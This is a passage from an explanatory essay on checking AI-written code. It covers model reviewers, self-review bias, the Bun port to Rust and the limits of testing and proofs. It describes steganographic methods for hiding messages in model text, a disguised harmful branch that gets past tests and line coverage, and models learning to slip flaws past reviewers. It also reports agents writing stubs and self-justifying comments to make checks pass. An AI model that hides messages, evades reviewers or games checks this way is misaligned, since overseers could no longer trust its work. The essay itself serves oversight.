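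Rewriting can also change what the code does, as happened when Wen and colleagues had models clean up obfuscated code, so a team would have to test the rewritten version. For most changes, this extra work is hard to justify unless the team has a particular reason to worry about secret communication. Automatic formatting takes little effort and makes code easier to read anyway.

### Messages in model-written text

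Language models make steganography in prose much more practical, because a model can generate several natural continuations at almost every point. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) showed that a fairly small open model could hide one passage inside an unrelated one of equal length, and that someone with the right key could recover the original exactly.

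The researchers tested the method on Reddit posts. A model scored the disguised texts as about as plausible as real posts, but it usually gave a disguised text a lower probability than the message hidden inside it. This difference only partly helps detection, because an inspector would rarely have both texts to compare. The method also had trouble with unpredictable messages. When the researchers hid a random-looking string of letters and digits, the disguised text came out in broken English, which suggests that passwords would be harder to hide this way than ordinary sentences.

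Many earlier methods of hiding messages worked only if the recipient knew the prompt behind the text. Rufail, Dash and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Synchronized Logit Steering*. In a test on 20 chat prompts, they recovered every message they managed to hide. Hiding messages lowered the model's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 73% to between 57% and 68%, depending on the variant. A similar loss in code could mean programs that fail their tests, which would limit how much an agent could hide without attracting attention.

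Rufail and colleagues note that rewording or reformatting a text can destroy many kinds of hidden message without changing the text's apparent meaning. The recipient needs the sender's exact choices to recover the message, and rephrasing a sentence replaces some of them. They rate their method as robust to edits but report no test of this, so it isn't clear how much rewording it would survive.

These results concern prose and haven't been shown to hold for code. Rufail and colleagues used software-engineering prompts in some of their statistical comparisons, but they didn't recover messages from code or check that programs containing them worked. Code probably has less room per line for a hidden message than prose does, because the language's rules and the project's tests exclude most alternatives. But comments and pull request descriptions are prose, and may have as much room as any other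 text. Projects also store code exactly as written, which helps a sender because a message could remain intact until someone edits that part of the file.

In both papers, the researchers designed the method and supplied the messages. The experiments show what is possible with deliberate effort, but none of this is evidence that deployed agents hide messages in code unprompted during ordinary work.

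## AI models as code reviewers

A company whose engineers can't read all of its code can also have a model review it. At the company that set out to double its output, AI review became routine as people reviewed a smaller share of changes. How much protection remains depends on which faults the model finds and what people do with its warnings.

### What a model reviewer does

The simplest model reviewer receives a diff and an instruction to list any problems. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in June 2024 to help people spot mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. Trębacz and colleagues drew on that work when they built a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but they say the earlier work was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

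A reviewer that is itself an agent can check whether a customer can spend the same voucher twice, which the diff for the discount function can't show. It can search the project for the files that record used vouchers, then write and run a short test that spends one twice.

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's commercial reviewer, describes how such a tool works:

1. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different type of problem.
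2. A verification step checks each suspected problem against how the code behaves and discards false alarms.
3. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining problems by severity and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line.

A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. A developer at the company mentioned above opened about 44 pull requests a month, so reviewing each one once would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 a month per developer. Repeating the review whenever the author updates a pull request would cost more.

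The tool doesn't block changes, even if it finds a serious bug. A change can also merge without any model having reviewed it if the review crashes or the company has reached its monthly spending limit. A team that wants a stricter rule can have its own software block merges based on the number of serious findings.

OpenAI's reviewer posts comments on GitHub in much the same way, but only about problems it rates P0 or P1, the categories for high-priority risks. An engineer who agrees with a comment can reply "@codex fix it", and an agent will change the code and update the pull request. An agent may therefore write, review and fix the code while the engineer does little more than pass on the reviewer's comments.

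Teams can also give the reviewer written rules. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives examples such as keeping customer data out of logs and not renaming something that another service depends on. Such rules are easy to miss when only a few people know them. Anthropic suggests requiring the reviewer to cite a line of source code for any claim about behaviour instead of inferring it from names. This is sensible because misleading names affected models in the obfuscation experiments. But the same instructions file can exclude whole directories from review, so a person should check any changes to it.

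### OpenAI's results with its own reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues had experienced engineers grade the AI reviewer's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and run code, it found more of the important problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review also made its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

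The grades are uncertain. In a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. More than once, she had dismissed a comment on her own code as wrong, then found after an hour's investigation that it was right.

In everyday use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The gap could mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about model-written code. Or people who delegated the work may be less able to recognise a good comment, or less interested in acting on it.

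A code change also doesn't prove that the comment was right, particularly if the author just told an agent to deal with it. Neither percentage measures how many faults the reviewer missed, including any in the 64% of agent-written pull requests it didn't comment on.

OpenAI's experiment on computing budgets measures missed faults more directly. The researchers took problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many a newer version found at different token budgets. The newer version found a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens the coding agent had used to write the code. It did consistently better on human-written code, and its recall fell faster on model-written code as the budget shrank. A company that reduces its reviewer's token budget would therefore lose the most protection on the code its agents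 write.

Trębacz and colleagues say review takes little compute because writing a correct change can require a broad search, while rejecting a faulty one may take only a single well-chosen check. In the discount function, testing a voucher of −500 cents reveals the overcharge. The advantage is smaller when the code is correct, because one passing test can't establish that.

These are a developer's results for its own product. The budget experiment includes only known faults, which an earlier model reviewer had found, so it can't reveal faults that both versions miss. Trębacz and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether new problems the reviewer reports are real without asking people to check.

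### When a warning is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because they expect engineers to bypass a noisy tool. They want the reviewer to post a comment when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

**P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0**

Suppose that catching a fault now saves 60 minutes of work later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. If the comment has a 60% chance of being right, its value in minutes is:

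**0.6 × 60 − 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 36 − 10 − 6 = +20**

If it has only a 20% chance, posting it does more harm than good:

**0.2 × 60 − 10 − 0.8 × 15 = 12 − 10 − 12 = −10**

Under these assumptions, a comment is worth posting if it has more than a one in three chance of being right. The threshold is lower for faults that would take longer to fix. A warning about a fault that would take 100 hours to fix would be worth posting even if it had only a 1 in 240 chance of being right.

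The formula therefore allows for a very sensitive reviewer for dangerous faults, even though OpenAI uses it to justify one that comments sparingly on everyday work. But it treats every false alarm as equally harmful. The tenth false alarm of the day probably does more harm than the first, because by then the engineer may have stopped reading the comments. The formula also needs a reliable estimate of the chance that a comment is correct, and a model can be overconfident.

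OpenAI makes a different tradeoff when it trains models to write code. Its automated checks are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms matter less because they don't take up an engineer's time. The checks can also use extra information about the task instead of inferring what the developer wanted. A company could also adjust this tradeoff after training by using a more sensitive reviewer for code that handles payments and a less sensitive one for personal scripts. Codex allows this because teams can give it different instructions for different parts of a project.

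### Rare harm and frequent false alarms

The first section showed how a reviewer's precision drops when faults are rare. Seriously harmful changes are probably much rarer than ordinary bugs, so the effect is stronger for them. Suppose 1 change in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer flags 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 changes:

| | Harmful | Sound |
|---|---|---|
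| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 97,902 |

The reviewer's precision is:

**90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%**

The reviewer catches nine in ten harmful changes, but only about one in 23 of its warnings is right. For half of its warnings to be right while still catching as many harmful changes, it could wrongly flag no more than roughly 1 in 1,100 sound changes.

The warnings may still be worth checking. Checking all 2,088 at ten minutes each would take 348 hours, or just under four hours for each harmful change found. That is a reasonable use of time if a harmful change could leak customer data. But it is hard to get engineers to take a warning seriously after the previous twenty were wrong. A company could have a slower, more expensive model examine the flagged changes first, since they make up only about 2% of all changes. This would help only if the second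 model rejected a much larger share of the false alarms than of the real warnings.

### What developers do with the comments

Independent studies in 2026 measured how people respond to model reviewers, mostly in open-source projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Many contained a suggestion, meaning replacement code that the pull request's author could apply directly. The study counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed the line to something closer to the suggested code than to the original, and the change was still there when the pull request merged.

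| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Average change in lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Average change in total cyclomatic complexity | −0.063 | +0.044 |

The last two rows cover only adopted suggestions that changed source code. Authors adopted about 14,500 suggestions from people and 14,600 from AI reviewers (the product of the first two rows), but they had to deal with more than three times as many suggestions from AI reviewers as from people.

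People may also have written replacement code mainly when they were confident in it. They wrote it in about 21% of the conversations they started, while the AI reviewers wrote it in 57% of theirs.

Some of the 83% of AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt may still have been useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. In 24.0% of cases, the developer made a different fix, which suggests that the comment had identified something worth changing. The suggested code was wrong in another 28.7% of cases, and 16.4% of the suggestions were unnecessary. These shares may not apply to suggestions that nobody answered, and at least 85% of the conversations started by AI reviewers ended without a reply.

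The increases in size and complexity were statistically significant but small. On average, AI suggestions added one decision point for every 23 adopted, while human suggestions removed one for every 16. The AI suggestions therefore give later reviewers slightly more code to follow. However, 38% of AI reviewers' suggestions were about defects, compared with 2% of people's, so some of the extra complexity may come from necessary repairs. Adding a check for negative vouchers, for example, also adds a branch.

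Human reviewers also helped oversight by asking questions, which can reveal that a change has no good reason behind it even when the code is correct. When they reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were questions or other attempts to understand the change, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% when they reviewed agents' code. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments either proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect.

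AI reviewers' comments were also harder to read than people's. They averaged 43 to 44 on a 100-point scale based on word and sentence length, while people's averaged 67 to 73. Technical names may lower these scores, but readability still matters because someone has to read the warnings as well as the code.

Another study found much higher acceptance, largely because it used a looser measure. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how often someone marked an AI comment as resolved on GitHub, which a developer can do without changing anything. In 341 Python projects, the rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

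The measure can also miss useful comments. The researchers read 470 unresolved discussions, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted or acted on the comment without marking it as resolved. In 112 others the developer defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 the comment was wrong. One developer pointed out that the suggested check was already four lines above in the code.

These rates don't show which tool is the best reviewer. Almost 89% of Codex's resolved comments were about functional defects, but many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Some of these Copilot comments are easy to accept without much thought.

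Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, tried to measure how much of the automated reviewers' output was useful. They used keywords to help identify comments that raised a critical or important issue, such as a crash, a security vulnerability or a performance problem, and defined a pull request's signal ratio as the share of its comments that did so. Among 98 pull requests that had comments only from automated reviewers and closed without merging, 60.2% had a signal ratio of at most 30%.

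The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute to pull requests being abandoned. In their data, 45.2% of pull requests with only automated reviewers were merged, compared with 68.4% of those with only human reviewers. But they didn't calculate signal ratios for the merged pull requests, where the comments may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also have left some changes to automated reviewers because they had no interest in merging them. The keywords may also have missed useful comments, since a bot dedicated to security scored only 27.6% even though security vulnerabilities counted as signal.

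The results may not hold for other samples either. The study used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, and Agarwal and colleagues note that studies of this dataset disagree about acceptance, review effort and the size of changes.

Estimates of how often people act on a model's comment range from about 17% to 73%. The studies differ in their tools, their projects, and whether they count a click, any change to the code, or a change that resembles the suggested one. None of these measures shows how many faults the models missed.

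### When one model writes and reviews

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. This is common elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. A model may judge its own code too leniently, or miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models for leniency by having them rate code and other actions. Sometimes a model rated a patch right after writing it, in the same conversation. Other times it rated the same patch in a new conversation, where the patch was presented as a user's submission.

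The researchers measured the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous message and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single message. The main change was that the models rated broken patches too highly.

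The effect also appeared when the code was insecure. The researchers planted comments in a project that asked for insecure code and seemed to come from the project's maintainers. They kept the patches in which the model had complied. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it treated the patch as its own. Having the model reason more didn't reliably reduce the effect.

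Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come mainly from the structure of the conversation. Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy. The bias was much weaker for code by other authors, so a company that tests its reviewer only on such code could overestimate how well the reviewer will judge code it wrote itself.

Reviewing its own code in a new conversation doesn't give a model any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the code. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If so, even a different company's model may miss some of the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

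Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced all 30 pieces, according to the experiment's logs. One review by Opus 4.6 in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Opus 4.6 at reviewing Opus 4.6's work.

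The experiment provides limited evidence about code because only 10 of the 30 pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. On the code, the original model actually scored higher than the reviewers from other companies. Song excluded one set of results because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song also couldn't verify the remaining same-model results against raw output.

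A second model can also make code worse. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models solve 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution and submitted a final version, without being able to run any code. These are the shares of final programs that passed all the tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
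|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably when it reviewed them, so a model can find some of its own mistakes. But when it reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke thirteen. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's solutions helped a lot, but the reviewed solutions were no better than Claude's own unreviewed ones and cost about twice as much.

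These reviewers rewrote the code, whereas most deployed reviewers post comments that an author can reject. The experiment is a reason not to apply a reviewer's changes automatically, but it doesn't show that a weaker reviewer is useless. GPT-5.5 fixed three faulty programs, and a person who could tell good changes from bad ones would have benefited from its review. Some teams assign more than one model reviewer to a change, as the software project Bun did (see the next section).

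Shared blind spots become more serious if the model writing the code learns to get flaws past the reviewer. Trębacz says that using one model for both jobs risks this happening by default, without a plan to deceive. Training could encourage this because it rewards whatever satisfies the checks.

OpenAI's main reply is that authors act on the reviewer's comments at similar rates whether Codex or a person wrote the pull request. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rates only cover faults the reviewer notices. If a model learned to write faults that its reviewer couldn't see, authors could still act on comments about its other faults just as often. A better test would be to plant faults designed by people or unrelated models and check whether the reviewer finds them.

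Trębacz and colleagues also present code review as one of several layers, along with monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, based largely on tests in which the researchers told the model to evade monitoring. When reasoning is harder to monitor, inspecting the code itself becomes more important.

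### Trusting a clean review

Engineers may also come to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz says OpenAI has already begun to see this. The company tells its engineers that the AI reviewer supports their judgement and doesn't replace it. It also tracks how many problems get past review, and reports that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes.

That decline is encouraging, but like the revert rates discussed earlier, it mainly reflects ordinary bugs that people have noticed.

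A clean review is some evidence that a change is safe. In the rare-harm example, 1 in 1,000 changes was harmful before review. Of the 97,912 changes that the reviewer didn't flag, only 10 were harmful, or about 1 in 9,800. That figure assumes the reviewer catches 90% of harmful changes. If it caught only 30% of the faults that an agent had deliberately disguised, a clean review would reduce the risk of such a fault only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400. An engineer who sees a review with no comments can't tell from it which case applies.

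Over-reliance also removes the protection a human reader would have added. Suppose the model misses ten harmful changes, and an engineer would catch seven of them by reading the code. If she skips the code because the model found nothing, all ten get through instead of three.

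## Checking code by tests and proofs instead of reading it

An engineer who skips a change because the model reviewer found nothing still relies on the model having read the code. Some developers would drop the reading and check only what the program does. At the online shop, an engineer would run the checkout with many prices and vouchers, and if every total was right, she would merge the change however the function was written. Two software teams went a long way towards this in projects of about a million lines each. One person reading carefully, at 200 lines an hour, would need about 5,000 hours to read either project, or two and a half working years.

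### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. The main account of the rewrite is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Bun's creator, Sumner, who discloses that he works at Anthropic and used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

The old code was in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could go wrong in this way. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the codebase would have needed about a year to move its 535,496 lines to Rust. Agents did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The work went in stages:

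1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448.
3. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They ran Bun's commands and then its tests, and fixed failures until everything passed.

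Sumner organised this as about 50 automated workflows. In a typical one, an agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewing agents saw the diff without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One of them noticed that a change passed a block of memory to another library to release later, while Rust would release the same block immediately. The code compiled, but it would have released the memory twice.

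Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the old program and the new one. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million assertions, which are individual checks that a result is as expected. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the change on 14 May, after the whole suite had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

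Besides checking the program's behaviour, he read much of the new code next to the old and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two. Because the agents had translated the code almost line by line, anyone who understood the Zig version could follow the Rust one. The port therefore shows what one person can do with tests, model reviewers and partial reading when there is a program people already understand to compare against.

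### Stubs and long comments

When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the project compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with stubs, which have the right names and inputs but don't do the work. A stub for the voucher function might return zero every time. It would compile, so the number of compile errors would fall without the port getting any closer to working.

The agents also began writing long comments explaining why their workarounds were acceptable. Sumner gave the reviewing agents a new rule that if a workaround needs a paragraph-long comment to justify it, "the code is wrong" and the agent has to fix it. He reports that the stubs and the comments stopped within a few hours of this one edit to the prompt.

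He gives no before-and-after counts, but the rule is a clever use of readability. Anyone can spot a long excuse without understanding the code below it. However, an agent could obey by deleting the comment and keeping the workaround, which would remove the only sign to later readers that something was wrong. Only a reviewer who reads the code can tell whether the agent fixed the problem.

### Faults that got past the tests

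By July the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in the two languages but behave differently. In simplified form, one of them was:

```rust
debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected_position);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks that it landed in the right place. The matching line in Zig adds the file in every version of the program, but Rust deletes the whole line from release builds, the versions that users get. In those builds the file never reached the list, and Bun's development server sometimes failed to refresh a page. Debug builds, which developers use for testing, worked correctly. A person comparing the two files would have seen matching lines, so the resemblance that made the port easy to read also hid this fault.

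Another regression would have been easier to catch by reading the code than by running the tests. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the port set the block size to 64. A comment described the number as a stand-in until a later phase of the work, but it stayed. This cut the limit from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and some real projects crashed when they reached it. The test suite evidently had no project that large, but anyone reading the comment could have seen that the line was unfinished.

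Tests can also change along with the code. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported critics' claims that the developers had adapted some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that no tests were skipped or deleted in the port. This doesn't contradict the critics, because a test can be edited without being skipped or deleted.

An agent can have good reason to edit a test. One of Bun's tests feeds it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expects an error message. The Rust version failed this test because it needed less memory for each level and could read the whole file. The sensible fix is to use a more deeply nested file. But an agent told to make failing tests pass could also weaken a test that had found a real fault, so someone has to read the edit to know which has happened.

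### A product that agents wrote from scratch

OpenAI's project had no older program to compare against. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code, starting from an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product.

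People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until they are all satisfied. Much of the remaining checking is of how the application behaves. Codex can start a private copy of the application, click through it in a browser and read its logs, so an engineer can require, for example, that it start in under 800 milliseconds. When Codex fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the application working after the fix. An engineer can judge the videos without reading any code, but they show only the case Codex chose to film.

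Codex wrote both the product and its tests, so those tests are weaker evidence than Bun's. If an agent wrongly believes that customers may use a voucher twice, it can write code that allows this and a test that expects it, and the test will pass. Bun's developers had built up most of their tests before the port began, so a misunderstanding during translation was likely to make a test fail.

The team also lets few checks block a merge. It often responds to flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others, by running them again. Lopopolo argues that when agents work this fast, mistakes are quick to correct and waiting holds up a lot of work. But a flaky test may be failing because of a real fault that appears only occasionally. If a fault makes a test fail on one run in five, a single rerun will pass four times in five.

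The team wants the code to be readable primarily to the agent, and Lopopolo says the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility". An agent can't see decisions that engineers made in a chat or keep in their heads, so the team records them in files next to the code. It prefers widely used, stable technologies, which are well covered in models' training data. In some cases it had the agent rewrite part of an outside library so that the agent could inspect all of the code. Automatic rules on program structure and file size, which the next section covers, serve the same purpose.

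Most of this would also help a new human colleague. But Lopopolo accepts code that "does not always match human stylistic preferences" as long as it is correct, maintainable and legible to later agents. If future agents could work with code that people find obscure, this standard would give the team no reason to avoid such code. People would then have to rely on AI tools to judge the program, as in Shavit's forecast.

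Untidy code also affected the agents' work, because Codex copies the patterns it finds, including poor ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up, but they have since written their principles down as rules. Agents now regularly search for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Lopopolo admits the team doesn't know how coherent the design of such a system will stay over the years. He also gives no defect figures, so the project is better evidence that agents can build and extend a working product than that unread code is safe.

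### A harmful branch that no test reaches

Bun's regressions were accidents. An author who wanted to get harmful code past a set of tests would have a much easier time, as this version of the voucher function shows:

```python
def discounted_price(price, voucher):
    if voucher == 1913:
        return 0
    return max(price - voucher, 0)
```

Suppose a shop's pricing function makes any order free for a customer with a voucher for exactly €19.13. The shop tests the function on a €50 order with a €10 voucher, the same order with no voucher, and a €10 order with a €50 voucher. It returns the right price each time.

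Random tests would help a little. If each test picks an expensive order and one of 100,000 possible voucher amounts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tests uses the harmful amount is:

**1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%**

Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300,000 tests. A computer can run a function this small that many times in a moment, but the author can make the branch depend on the price as well. With 100,000 possible prices, reaching 95% would take about 30 billion tests. A condition that depended on the date or on a long secret code would make random testing impractical.

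Coverage tools are a common defence. They record which lines the tests have run, and here they would report that `return 0` never ran. But the author can hide the branch inside a line that always runs:

```python
def discounted_price(price, voucher):
    return max(price - voucher, 0) * (voucher != 1913)
```

The comparison counts as 0 for this voucher and as 1 for every other, so the function behaves as before. A single test now runs every line, so full line coverage doesn't show that the tests check every case that matters.

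A competent reviewer would question the number 1913 in either version within seconds. Reading works well on this fault because she doesn't have to guess which input triggers it. In the `debug_assert!` example, a test of the release build would have exposed a fault that she would probably have missed. Reading and testing miss different faults, so a team that gives up one loses protection it can't recover by doing more of the other.

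More powerful testing tools have the same limit. After the port, Bun's team set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program generates unusual inputs and checks for failures. By July, it had run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to around 15 pull requests. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, but it wouldn't detect that a €50 order had been wrongly priced at zero unless someone had specified the right price.

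### How a machine checks a proof

A proof can cover every input at once. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification. For the voucher function it works like this:

1. **Specification.** For all whole-number prices and vouchers of at least zero, the result is `price - voucher` if the voucher is no larger than the price, and zero otherwise.
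2. **Code.** The clear version returns `max(price - voucher, 0)`.
3. **Proof.** If the voucher is no larger than the price, then `price - voucher` is at least zero, so `max` returns it. If the voucher is larger, `price - voucher` is negative, so `max` returns zero. There are no other cases.
4. **Checker.** A program confirms that each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic, and that the cases cover all the inputs.

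The harmful version can't pass the proof checker. When the price is 5,000 cents and the voucher is 1,913 cents, the specification requires 3,087 but the code returns zero. No valid proof that the code meets the specification can exist, and the checker rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they look.

Proof checking suits code whose author nobody fully trusts. A model can write the code and the proof, and a person doesn't need to read the proof or know what the model intended. The person does have to trust the proof checker, which can be a fairly small program that many projects share. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding what programs do, but it doesn't prevent proof checking, because the checker doesn't have to find the proof. If the model can't supply one, the team can refuse the code.

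The work of understanding moves to the specification. Suppose the reviewer had asked for something weaker:

**0 ≤ result ≤ price**

This specification rules out negative prices and overcharging, the two faults she has worried about so far, but it allows free orders because zero lies within the limits. A model could therefore write a correct proof that the harmful version meets the specification. The checker would accept the proof, even though the code could give away the shop's stock.

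Reading a specification is much less work than reading code only when the specification is much shorter. For a fast sorting routine, the specification might require only that the output contain the same items as the input, in increasing order, while the code is hundreds of lines long. Even a specification this short is easy to get wrong. If its writer forgot to require the same items, a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. For the voucher function, the full specification is about as long as the code and nearly repeats it, so the reviewer gains very little by reading it instead.

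Nobody has a complete specification for the whole shop. It would have to cover refunds, tax, expired vouchers and two customers buying the last item at once. It would also have to forbid harmful actions that don't affect the results. A function proved to return the right price could still send the customer's address to a stranger, unless the specification or the language rules that out. Formal verification therefore suits small, critical parts with a stable purpose better than a whole product whose requirements change every week.

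### A compiler that proves one property

Rust gives programmers a limited guarantee of this kind without requiring specifications or proofs, because its compiler checks ordinary code against fixed rules about memory. Sumner chose Rust partly because compiler errors enforce those rules more reliably than a style guide and human reviewers can.

The guarantee has exceptions. Programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which permits operations the compiler can't check and makes the author responsible for them. In July, Bun had about 13,000 uses of the keyword, covering roughly 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, takes the number of these blocks as a sign that the port didn't deliver the memory safety meant to justify it. Sumner replies in effect that 78% of the blocks are a single line, often a call to a library in another language, and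 that he expects the number to fall.

The `unsafe` keyword helps human reviewers, even though it marks 27,000 lines. The old Zig code had no such keyword, so a dangerous memory operation could be anywhere. At 200 lines an hour, one person could now read every unsafe block in about 135 hours. A full review would take longer, because whether an unsafe line is correct often depends on the code around it, but a small team could do it.

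Software can also check unsafe code for faults. According to Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), three days after the merge the project added Miri, which runs Rust code and reports violations of the memory rules. The same change repaired a serious fault in how one data structure shared access to memory. The fault had probably been there when the million assertions passed.

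Miri can't certify the code either. The Rust project warns that Miri examines only particular executions, such as those in a test suite. Any violation it finds means the code is certainly faulty, but it may find none simply because the developers haven't tried the right input.

Memory safety is also only one property to check. The voucher function with the free-order branch would compile in safe Rust without a warning, because making an order free doesn't violate memory safety.

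### When spot checks are enough

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) sets out conditions under which a person can accept a model's claim without seeing how the model reached it. The person chooses which details to check and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. For the passed checks to count as evidence, each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. The person must also have a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly.

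Their main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. Suppose the claim breaks down into 100 separate requirements, such as one speaker's two sessions not overlapping. If there is a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so a check of one requirement at random finds it at least 1% of the time. The chance that a false claim passes a check is at most:

**q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)**

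Here *q* is the most often that a false claim could pass a check that the person does correctly, 0.99 in this case, and *c* is the least often that she does it correctly. If *c* is 0.9, then q̄ = 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄, and one failure ends the review. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the evidence has to reach 1/0.05 = 20:

**log 20 / log(1/0.991) ≈ 332 checks**

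That is far too many for a person, who could more easily check all 100 requirements once. Spot checks are worthwhile when a false claim fails a large share of them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two large tables of numbers, where a short random test exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. If the person makes no mistakes, five such tests leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. With the error rates the paper assumes for people, that chance is 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for someone who redoes the whole multiplication in one go.

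Code has the same problem as the schedule, but in an extreme form. The claim that a function never gives away an order covers every possible input, and a dishonest author can make it false for only one of them, so a random input has almost no chance of exposing the fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude from their guarantees any claim about how a program behaves on every input. They also warn that checking a formal statement doesn't show that it matches what someone originally meant, which is the problem with the weak voucher specification.

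Their conditions fit a single output better than a program. A shop could run separate, simple code at checkout to confirm that each bill's total equals the price minus the voucher. This would catch the free order when it happened, but it works only when the output is easy to check and the shop can still stop the harm.

The researchers haven't tested the method on people. In related simulations, which left out the method's random checks, one model questioned another about its answers to exam questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to hard science questions, the smaller Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a weaker model. On a harder exam, where Sonnet answered honestly, Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones. Questioning a program's author is therefore a poor substitute for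 checking the program when the program is too difficult for the questioner.

### The dispute over reading code

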